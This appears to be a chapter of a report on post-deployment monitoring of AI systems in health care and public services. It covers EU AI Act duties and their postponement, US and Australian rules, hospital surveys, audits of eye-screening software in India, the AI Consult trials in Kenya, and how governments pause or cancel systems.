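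Publishing responses to complaints makes it harder for deployers to ignore people quietly. The developers of Hyperscribe, the AI agent in *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, linked each of 107 comments from clinicians to an investigation and recorded the outcome. One fix enabled the software to distinguish past medication orders from current ones. Another outcome was "customer education", used when the software worked as designed but the user had expected something else. That label can hide a sound objection, like the ergoCub workers' fears about privacy. If a deployer publishes each complaint with its answer, outsiders can judge whether the software or the user's expectation needs correcting. ECNL similarly recommends publishing the whole impact assessment, not just a summary. Publication doesn't guarantee change, however, because a deployer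 could still politely refuse every request.

The people affected would have more power if they had a right to trigger a review or a halt. CSIRO comes close to this before launch by recommending that stakeholders take part in the final review and sign-off. After launch, a programme could let any four members of a 12-person panel demand an investigation within two weeks, and let nine members suspend the disputed part of the system. Requiring more members for a suspension would prevent a small group from blocking the service.

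The right way to halt a system depends on what people would get without it. If the eye-screening programme simply closed, some patients would lose their sight while they waited, so during a halt specialists should read every image until the investigation ends. Suspending a welfare-fraud model would do less harm, because caseworkers can take over. There is little evidence yet for any of these proposals. Deployers could test them by recording how often panels use their right to call a halt and what the investigations find. The panel would also need regular access to the programme's error rates and complaints, or its members would have to decide on a halt from their own experience alone.

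## What monitoring do laws and official rules require?

Without a legal requirement, a deployer can choose how much power to give a patients' panel, and can stop monitoring when money runs short. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, contains detailed duties to monitor AI in use, but as of December 2026 most of them have no practical effect yet.

### The EU's postponed start

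The Act places its heaviest duties on two kinds of "high-risk" system. The first kind is used for a purpose the Act lists, in fields such as employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. Amsterdam's Smart Check would probably have been in this group. The second kind is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside safety assessment. This includes much medical software.

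These duties were to start in August 2026 for listed uses and a year later for products. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Governments had until August 2025 to appoint the authorities. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), only a limited number, including Ireland, Italy and Latvia, had notified the Commission of their official contact points a year later.

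The Omnibus did not postpone the chapter containing the provider's duties to monitor a system and report serious incidents. A policy tracker, Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus on AI*, lists these duties as in force since 2 August 2026 for AI in regulated products. But the Omnibus did postpone the rule that defines a high-risk system and the requirements that the monitoring is meant to check, so it is unclear whether anyone can enforce the duties before the postponed rules take effect.

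Systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Drift can make an exempt system worse even if its design stays the same, and a company may put off a useful redesign to keep its exemption.

### Who must monitor what

The Act uses "provider" to mean the developer, or whoever sells the system under their own name. Once the rules apply, providers and deployers will share four main duties.

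| Duty | Who | What | How often | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-market monitoring | Provider | Performance and continued compliance | Throughout the system's life, at no fixed interval | Provider; authorities can inspect the plan |
| Monitoring in use | Deployer | Operation, following the provider's instructions | No fixed interval | Provider; the national authority if a risk appears |
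| Fundamental-rights impact assessment | Public bodies, private providers of public services, some lenders and insurers | People at risk, likely harms, oversight, complaints | Before first use, with updates when the deployer thinks something has changed | National authority |
| Serious-incident report | Provider, or the deployer if it cannot reach the provider | Deaths and other serious harm, breaches of fundamental-rights law | Within 15 days, or sooner for the gravest cases | National authority, then the Commission |

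The provider must collect and analyse performance data "actively and systematically", according to the European Commission's *Article 72* page, which carries the amended text. The data can come from deployers or other sources, and the effort should be proportionate to the technology and its risks. According to the Commission's *Recital 155*, monitoring is meant to let providers learn from experience and correct faults in time. The Commission was supposed to adopt a binding template for the monitoring plan. The Omnibus replaced this requirement with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk rules start.

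According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must give trained people the authority to oversee the system. If deployers have reason to think the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the relevant authority. This resembles a stop rule, except that nobody has to decide beforehand what counts as a reason. Deployers must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If the instructions for eye-screening software don't mention checking the patients it clears, a clinic could arguably comply without ever measuring missed disease.

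Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. An eye-screening programme would have to keep them much longer, as far as privacy law allows, to learn from patients who lose their sight years after a wrong all-clear.

A new rule in the Omnibus makes it easier to compare groups. Data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity, but providers and deployers of any AI system may now use such data to find and correct bias when this is strictly necessary and no other data will do. They must limit access to the data, share it with nobody else and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Deletion could make later checks harder. After Amsterdam corrected its model's bias against foreign nationals, the live pilot showed bias against Dutch applicants, which a team that had deleted its nationality data could have missed. The rule also permits deployers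 to look for bias but does not require them to.

### Impact assessments before launch

A fundamental-rights impact assessment describes how the deployer will use the system, for how long and how often, whom it may affect and how it could harm them. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, the assessment also covers human oversight and what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. The deployer sends the results to the national authority. Under the Omnibus, the deployer can refer to its data protection assessment instead of repeating the same material.

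The duty applies only to listed uses, so a public clinic whose eye-screening software is high-risk solely because it is a medical device would not have to assess its effect on patients' rights in this way. A welfare office would have to, but Amsterdam's pilot revealed bias even after the city had completed a human rights assessment and several others. A deployer that reviews its assessment only when it believes something has changed may never compare what it expected with the errors people suffer.

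National governments may be able to require more than the AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, an academic article, argues that the assessment is a minimum, whereas the Act fully harmonises the duties of providers, so governments cannot add to them. On that reading, a government could require its welfare offices to repeat the assessment every year and include error rates by group.

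### When something goes seriously wrong

A serious incident under the Act is one that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report it as soon as it establishes a likely link with the system, and at most 15 days after it or the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The European Commission's *Article 73* page gives shorter limits of ten days for a death and two for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread infringement. A provider that doesn't have all the facts can send an incomplete report. It must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days and notify the Commission.

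For medical devices, the AI Act's reporting duty covers only breaches of fundamental rights, because device law has its own rules on deaths and injuries. The same eye-screening software could therefore lead to a report under device law if a patient goes blind and under the AI Act if it discriminates against a minority.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes incident reporting as an early warning system for harmful patterns. But the time limit for reporting starts only when somebody becomes aware of the harm, and nobody could have recognised the bias in the American hospital software without comparing groups. Reporting therefore depends on monitoring to find this kind of harm. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* criticises the Act as vague about when an incident is serious. The final guidance was due in August 2025 but had not appeared by summer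 2026.

### American and Australian rules

In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which covers "high-impact" AI in US federal agencies. This is AI whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The memorandum gave agencies a year to adopt minimum practices, including testing before launch, an impact assessment, ongoing monitoring for harmful effects, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. An agency must stop using a system that does not comply, unless its chief AI officer waives a requirement in writing.

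That sanction is stronger than a duty to write a plan, but the agency itself judges whether its system complies. The memorandum also doesn't cover cities, states or private hospitals, so it would not have applied to New York City's MyCity chatbot.

The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices in the United States, relies mainly on review before sale and reports of harm afterwards. Manufacturers generally have 30 days to report a death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that could cause either if it recurred. The agency can order follow-up studies of some devices, but it does not routinely require makers of AI devices to publish how accurate the devices are in use. In September 2025 it asked for public comment on how to measure that accuracy and detect drift. Its injury reports have the same weakness as the EU's, because a hospital may not connect a missed disease with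 the software.

In Australia, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 38*, part of a technical standard for government AI, is more specific about what to look for. Agencies must test a system periodically after launch and track its performance and drift using measures defined in advance. They must also monitor how well people and the system work together. The statement suggests watching users, as researchers did in the Thai eye clinics, and surveying them.

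Statement 38 also tells agencies to monitor for unintended consequences. It suggests tracing how staff use the outputs, giving people ways to contest them, and checking whether some groups are missing from the data because they don't use the system. An agency that followed this advice could notice the patients who leave an eye clinic before being photographed. But Statement 38 sets no testing interval or error limit and does not tell agencies to send the results to an outside body.

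### How much of the world has enforceable rules?

*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) assessed government action in 135 countries between November 2023 and September 2025. Almost every country had made some commitment, but the average score was about 35 out of 100. Where a country had a law, policy or strategy on a topic, the researchers found evidence that the government had acted on it in only 55% of cases overall and 45% in developing countries.

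The most common action was training. Seventy countries had run courses or workshops, while 28 had an independent oversight body and 22 had a system for monitoring and evaluation. Policies were also often non-binding. When a policy covered a topic, its provisions were non-binding in 78% of cases in developing countries, compared with 42% in developed countries. One exception is Ethiopia's data protection law, which lets people contest decisions made solely by a machine and ask for a human to intervene.

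Even the figures for binding rules overstate what is currently in force. The index recorded 76 gains in enforceability since its previous edition, and Adams and colleagues attribute 51 of them mainly to the EU AI Act. Some parts of the Act already apply, such as its bans on certain uses, but lawmakers postponed the duties for high-risk systems after the index had finished collecting data. The index relies on public evidence, so it may miss work that governments do not publicise. It also covers only what governments do about AI and does not measure how often people suffer harm.

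### Public registers

A public register lets people find out that a system exists, which they need to know before they can challenge it. Under the EU AI Act, public authorities may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU's database. US federal agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI. But only 18% of the countries in the index require governments to disclose their algorithms, the lowest figure for any policy topic it covers.

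Amsterdam's register entry on Smart Check still omits the pilot's results. Requiring each entry to include the date and result of the latest check would make such gaps easier to see.

The EU has reduced what some public entries must contain. A provider can classify a system with a listed use as not high-risk if it decides the system poses no significant risk to people. The provider must still register the system and document its reasoning, but the Omnibus removed the short summary of that reasoning from the public entry. National authorities can ask for the full assessment, but outsiders have less information with which to dispute the provider's decision.

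### What incident databases count

Incident databases collect reports of harm caused by many different systems, often from news stories. The European Commission wants its reporting rules to align with one of these databases, the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor. Adams and colleagues report that another, the AI Incident Database, recorded 46% more incidents in 2025. They also say that many harms never appear in such records because people have no accessible way to report them or cannot see how a system works.

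Reports of harm can rise by 46% without AI becoming more harmful. Suppose 1,000 people are harmed each year and reporters pick up 100 of the cases. If they pick up 146 the next year, the count rises by 46% even though the same number of people were harmed. If the use of AI doubled over the same period, reports per use would have fallen by 27%. Neither calculation gives the true rate of harm, because nobody knows how many cases went unreported. A database is more useful to a team as a source of failures to test for in its own system.

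### What the rules leave out

In the EU, a charity that deploys a high-risk system must monitor it and report serious incidents, just as a company must. It needs a rights assessment only if it provides public services or uses the system for certain lending or insurance decisions. But many public-good systems fall outside these rules. An app that advises farmers, a map of forest loss or a camera that counts tigers would probably not be high-risk. Data protection law may still apply when such a system records people, as the cameras at Corbett did, but it would not require anyone to check for social effects such as women no longer singing.

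Even where the rules apply, none of them sets a level of acceptable harm. Suppose one eye-screening programme plans to act when sensitivity falls below 85%, and another only when it falls below 60%. Both have a monitoring plan, and the EU's article on monitoring sets no minimum that would rule out the second. Lawmakers have a reason not to set a single limit, since an error rate that is acceptable for a second look at a photograph would be too high for issuing a fine. They could instead require each deployer to choose its own limit before launch, publish it and name the person who must act when it is crossed. Spain's non-binding guideline already offers example thresholds.

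### Do heavy duties stop useful projects?

The case for lighter rules is that paperwork costs a small team proportionately more than a large company. The Omnibus makes this case in its preamble, adding that most EU companies are small and that late standards made compliance more burdensome than expected. The check of 500 unflagged patients described earlier would alone use a tenth of a $250,000 grant. If such costs stop a sound screening tool from reaching a district without eye specialists, some people there will lose their sight. The preamble cites consultations with those affected by the rules but does not estimate how many useful projects the duties would prevent.

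A common reply is to scale the duties to the risk, as the Act partly does. Providers may adapt their monitoring to the technology and its dangers. Small companies can use simpler documents and a quality-management system suited to their size, provided they stay rigorous enough to comply.

However, small developers can also build high-risk systems. Two people can write software that screens a million patients, and a missed disease harms a patient just as much when the developer is small. Shorter forms make sense for a small team, but the checks should depend on how many people the system reaches and how badly it could hurt them. A pilot with a few dozen volunteers might need only a named contact, a complaints line and a written rule for when to stop, with stricter checks as it grows.

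Sharing the work would reduce the cost further. If a faulty update affected ten small clinics, a provider that pooled their results could detect the fall in sensitivity in about a tenth of the time one clinic would take. The EU's monitoring rule allows for this, because providers are expected to use data from deployers. But a clinic can contribute only if it checks some of the patients the software cleared, and those checks need funding.

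## Does monitoring catch harm, and do organisations act on it?

Most American hospitals that use predictive AI say they check how it performs. There is much less evidence about what they find and whether they act on it.

### How many organisations check?

A 2025 study in *Health Affairs* used a 2023 survey of 2,425 American acute-care hospitals. About 65% of them used predictive models, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health, where the lead author works. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that, of the hospitals using such models, 61% had evaluated them for accuracy with their own data and 44% for bias.

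The share depends on how many of its models a hospital must check to be counted. The 44% matches the share of hospitals that checked all or most of their models for bias that year. If hospitals that checked only a few are included, the share is 73% for bias and 80% for accuracy.

In the 2024 survey, 79% of hospitals with predictive AI said they evaluated or monitored at least some of their models after launch, and 58% said they did so for all or most of them. Another 18% did not know, although the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's computer systems. Small and rural hospitals were less likely to test for accuracy and bias. Only about half of the hospitals replied, and nobody verified their answers.

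Governments may know less than hospitals about how well their AI systems work. For *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 public organisations to list their AI systems. They listed 433, of which 120 were in use. The organisations did not know whether 35% of the systems in use met expectations, in some cases because nobody had set a goal beforehand. About two-thirds of the 433 mainly served internal processes, so a system with unknown results may be a transcription tool rather than a benefits model.

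The auditors' full report in Dutch, the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), contains more worrying findings about risk. Organisations could not show that they had weighed the risks of 54% of the 433 systems. The same was true of a third of the systems they rated as high-risk. A few organisations were unsure whether they used any systems of the kinds EU law was about to ban. The auditors relied on the organisations' own answers.

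### Quarterly checks on eye screening in India

Since 2018, the Aravind Eye Hospitals in southern India have worked with Google and its partner Verily to use the same eye-screening software that Google tested in Thailand. The software has screened more than 600,000 people in India. About once a quarter, the monitoring team drew roughly 400 random images from all the sites using the software, and three American eye specialists graded each one. The sample included images from people the software had cleared, so the team could measure how often it missed disease.

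*Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* reports results for 4,537 Aravind patients at 45 sites between January 2019 and July 2023. For severe or worse retinopathy, the software had a sensitivity of 97.0% and a specificity of 96.4%. It graded four severe cases as moderate, but the programme refers moderate cases too, so all 146 people with severe disease got a referral. By the 3 ÷ n rule, the true miss rate could still be about 2%. The researchers estimate that the programme has referred 22,200 severe cases, and 2% of that number is roughly 450.

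The software did slightly worse on a wider group of sight-threatening conditions, which includes swelling at the centre of the retina. It failed to refer 3.7% of patients with these conditions. At that rate, it would have missed about 2,200 of the 600,000 people. At many sites an eye specialist also reviewed each patient, but the diabetes clinics relied on the photograph and the software's grade.

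The audit also found that the software could not grade the images of 32.5% of people over 60, compared with 14.9% of younger people. Because the programme refers everyone with an ungradable image, older patients were more likely to have to make another journey. The researchers say a hospital could adjust the software's standard for image quality, but they do not describe one that did.

These results are good evidence that the software worked well, but they have limitations. The study left out images on which the three specialists could not agree, which were probably among the hardest. The main figures also pool four and a half years, so they could hide a bad quarter. The sample contained about eight severe cases a quarter, so a fall in sensitivity from 97% to 87% would take about a year to detect. Google and Verily employees helped write the study, which recommends that all makers of medical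 AI publish such figures, even though collecting them is costly.

### Unheeded alerts in Kenyan clinics

Monitoring did change how people used a system in Nairobi. Penda Health, a social enterprise with 16 clinics in and around the city, relies on clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. In January 2025 it gave half of these officers a new version of AI Consult. The tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the officer's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Officers must acknowledge a red signal before they continue, but they can reject its advice.

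*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics. Each clinic had randomly assigned half its officers to use an AI decision support tool. Doctors rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. In the main study period, officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

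Those gains came after Penda discovered that its staff were not acting on many of the alerts. Its main indicator was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last signal was still red. For comparison, the software also ran silently for officers without access. At first the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, so the alerts were making little difference.

Observers Penda sent to watch officers at work noticed that the software had slowed down because so many officers were using it at once, so its advice arrived after the officer had made a decision. Penda rewrote the code to bring the average response time below three seconds. It also told officers how their rates compared with their colleagues' and arranged for respected colleagues to coach them every week. The left-in-red rate fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others.

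Patients' care seems to have improved as well. In the first month, officers with the tool made 4.3% fewer treatment errors than those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After the repairs and coaching, they made 12.7% fewer. By a rough calculation from the published confidence intervals, chance alone would produce a change this large about 7% of the time. The officers had also had more practice by then, which may explain part of the improvement.

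The indicator was useful but imperfect. Doctors found treatment errors in 68% of the visits where the treatment signal ended on red, but also in 34% of those where it ended on green, so a manager who read green as "no error" would miss many mistakes. Officers may also learn to write notes that turn the signal green without treating patients any better. Coaching did not work for everyone, as the officers who left the most alerts unresolved slipped back towards the end.

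Penda also reviewed 12 safety reports from the study period, two of which concerned deaths. The software had produced red alerts in both cases. One patient, a young adult with chest pain, saw an officer in the comparison group, where alerts were hidden by design. The other, an infant with low oxygen, was treated early in the rollout, when red alerts did not always appear on the screen. The reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice caused harm, but judged that both deaths might have been prevented if staff had seen and followed the alerts. Any organisation that hides alerts to get a fair comparison should decide beforehand which ones staff must still see.

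OpenAI, which makes the model, paid for the study, selected the doctors who rated the visits and took part in the analysis.

### Did the patients do better?

A later trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), was more independent of OpenAI, though some of its authors worked for Penda. It randomly assigned 103 Penda officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the result was compatible with anything from 45% lower to 8% higher odds. The tool did improve the officers' notes, diagnoses and treatment plans, according to an expert panel.

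The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It judged 92% at least mostly safe and appropriate, and about 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers rejected the advice in 23% of cases and followed only part of it in another 57%. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, so it reflects how staff respond to good alerts when nobody presses them to act.

Treatment failures were too rare for a trial of this size to detect a modest benefit. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that detecting one would take about 139,000 people (*This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, Michigan Public, 2026). Mateen works for PATH, the non-profit that sponsored the trial with money from the Gates Foundation. Penda handles about 400,000 visits a year and already phones patients eight days later, though only about 40% respond. If it kept a comparison group and all those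 visits qualified, it could collect enough outcomes from routine care in under a year.

In Kenya, monitoring showed that staff were missing or ignoring alerts, and Penda's response roughly halved the share of visits with unresolved alerts. Nobody has yet shown that patients recovered more often as a result.

### What makes governments stop?

Coaching can help when people use a sound tool badly, but if the tool itself does harm, the deployer may have to withdraw it. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) identified 61 government systems that authorities in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States had paused or cancelled. Some, such as Robodebt, did not use AI. More than half of the 61 were in policing and law. The researchers recorded every factor that had influenced each decision to pause or cancel.

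| Factor | Systems, out of 61 |
|---|---|
| Agency's or politicians' doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |

Most decisions had several causes, averaging about 2.4 recorded factors per system. Doubts inside government were the most common factor, which suggests that agencies do respond to poor performance. But an agency criticised in the press may prefer to say that its system was ineffective, and the count doesn't distinguish agencies that found a fault themselves from those that admitted one under pressure. The "legal action" row also includes bans passed by nine city councils, so it overstates the role of the courts.

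Authorities often acted late. They cancelled 31 of the 61 systems when these were already in use, and only nine after a pilot, as Amsterdam later did with Smart Check. The other 21 were still in development or covered by a pre-emptive ban. Of the 31 cancellations of systems in use, 17 involved critical media coverage and 18 followed a government review or legal challenge. In Michigan, an automated system wrongly accused thousands of unemployed people of fraud between 2013 and 2015, and they had to prove their innocence.

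An outside review can lead to an earlier decision about whether to use a system. The German state of Baden-Württemberg invited independent researchers to evaluate a burglary prediction system while police were still testing it, and their findings contributed to the state's decision not to go ahead with it.

Redden and colleagues found their cases through experts, news stories and public documents. They probably missed systems that agencies quietly switched off after poor results in internal tests, so their list may exaggerate the importance of journalists and campaigners. The list also contains no harmful systems that are still running, so it can't show how often pressure or monitoring succeeds. They collected the cases in 2020, before governments began to use chatbots based on large language models.

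A cancelled system has not necessarily failed. Of the 141 cancelled systems in the Dutch audit, 82 had performed as well as expected or better. Organisations ended some because they had no capacity to develop them further.

### What should happen after an alarm?

The IHI, an American institute that works to improve health care, describes formally re-evaluating whether a tool should remain in use. Keyes and colleagues likewise treat monitoring as a basis for decisions such as which systems to update. Both approaches require someone who knows what to do when monitoring finds a problem.

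Suppose that an update to the software in the invented eye-screening programme raises missed disease from 12 to 20 cases per 1,000 all-clears, and that the quarterly audit catches it. A complete response would have six parts:

1. A stop rule. The medical director stops automatic all-clears if specialists find 13 or more missed cases among the quarter's 650 audited images. If nothing has changed, chance will trigger this rule about once every four or five years. It will catch a real rise to 20 per 1,000 in the first quarter only about half the time, so the programme should also act on reports from patients and staff.
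2. Authority to pause. The director can act without permission from the funder or the supplier. A different person approves the restart, so that nobody has to overrule their own decision under pressure from a growing queue.
3. A fallback service. Specialists read the images of the 780 people a week who would otherwise get an automatic all-clear. At two minutes each, this takes 26 hours a week, which the programme has to arrange before launch. If it can find only 13 hours, it should invite about half as many people.
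4. Notice to those harmed. About 10,100 people received an all-clear during the quarter, and about 200 of them have the disease. The programme tells all of them at once that it is rechecking their results and which symptoms need urgent care. Waiting until it knows who is sick would spare thousands of people some worry, but would leave the 200 without a warning.
5. Correction of past decisions. Specialists reread the stored images, starting with those that scored just below the threshold. The whole task takes about 340 hours. In a benefits system, the equivalent is to find every decision made under the faulty rule and repay people without waiting for them to appeal, which Australia was slow to do with Robodebt.
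6. A check that the repair worked. The programme tests the corrected software on the old images, including those of healthy people, because a version that flagged everyone would also find every missed case. It then runs the software silently while specialists continue to read all the images. The programme needs about 155 sick patients to tell a sensitivity of 90% from one of 83%, and it sees that many in two weeks.

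The procedure takes specialists several hundred hours, most of which they spend correcting past decisions. More frequent audits would reduce that time, because fewer people would receive a wrong result before an audit found the problem. A deployer that has not saved its images or the reasons for its decisions cannot carry out the fifth step.

### How strong is the evidence?

The Indian and Kenyan studies show that monitoring can measure errors and reveal problems that earlier tests missed. They don't show how much harm it prevents, because neither compared sites that monitored their software with similar sites that did not. The Kenyan study comes closest because Penda had a comparison group throughout, but it compared officers with and without the tool. Everyone with the tool also received coaching, so the study can't separate the effect of the coaching from that of the tool.

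The published cases are also a biased sample, because companies have more reason to publish figures when their software does well in use. Lists of cancelled systems have the opposite bias, since they contain mainly failures that became public. Combining the two would not show what share of systems cause harm or what share of faults monitoring catches.

A funder could test monitoring more directly. If it supported 40 clinics with the same software, it could choose 20 at random to begin audits and follow the response procedure at once, while the others started a year later. At the end of the year, outside specialists would reread a random sample of images from all 40 and count the missed cases. The clinics would have to tell any patients whose disease the specialists found. Many clinics can't afford to start immediately, which makes the year's delay easier to justify.

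### Can small projects afford it?

Monitoring takes a large amount of work however few patients a programme screens. An audit like the one in India, with three readers for each of 400 images, takes about 40 hours a quarter at two minutes per reading. That is about five seconds per patient for a programme that screens 30,000 people a quarter, but 2.4 minutes per patient for a clinic that screens 1,000. One specialist could read all of the clinic's images without any software in less time, at two minutes per patient.

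A small clinic can reduce the cost by using one reader and fewer images, but it will then take longer to detect a fault. It can also pool its results with other clinics. If it can do neither, it may be better off without the software, at least if it can find a specialist to read the images.

Hospitals already seem to face this problem. In a Black Book Research survey of 182 American hospital leaders in late 2025, the median hospital planned to spend 4.2% of its IT quality or safety budget on AI governance and safety. Large health systems planned to spend 6.8% and small hospitals 2.3% (Advisory Board, 2025). The survey comes from a market-research company, and these percentages don't show whether the money is enough. But a small hospital's smaller share also comes out of a smaller budget, and the hospital needs to check about as many images as a large health system does.

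The price of the software can leave out these costs. AI Consult costs about four cents per patient, but that pays only for using the language model, not for the people who watched officers at work, coached them and reviewed the safety reports.

### Who should do the checking?

A deployer that monitors itself knows the system and can act quickly, as Penda did, but it also has reasons to avoid bad news. The Dutch auditors warned that government organisations have an incentive to classify their systems as low-risk, because doing so exempts them from the stricter legal requirements. Participants in NIST's workshops saw little incentive for organisations to share incident reports.

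Outside checks are becoming more common. Dutch state auditors have examined government algorithms in their yearly audits since 2022. According to the INTOSAI Journal's *Experiences on Auditing Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence in the Dutch Government*, the auditors rate each safeguard as effective, partly effective or ineffective, then rate the remaining risk. If the safeguards are ineffective, they always rate the risk as high, even if nobody has reported harm. In the United States, the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, launched a certification for responsible use of AI in June 2026. HIT Consultant (2026) reports that the certification's standards cover monitoring of safety performance, as well as governance, data, bias and training.

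Yearly audits and certificates can't replace a deployer's own frequent checks. But an outsider can usefully take over judging whether the software was right, since that is where a deployer could most easily be lenient with itself. Two small clinics could do this almost for free if their specialists read each other's audit images.

An independent monitor also needs the right to publish its findings. Kenya's health authority launched its premium model despite IDinsight's warning. A contract that allowed IDinsight to publish its findings after 30 days would have made the warning harder to ignore.
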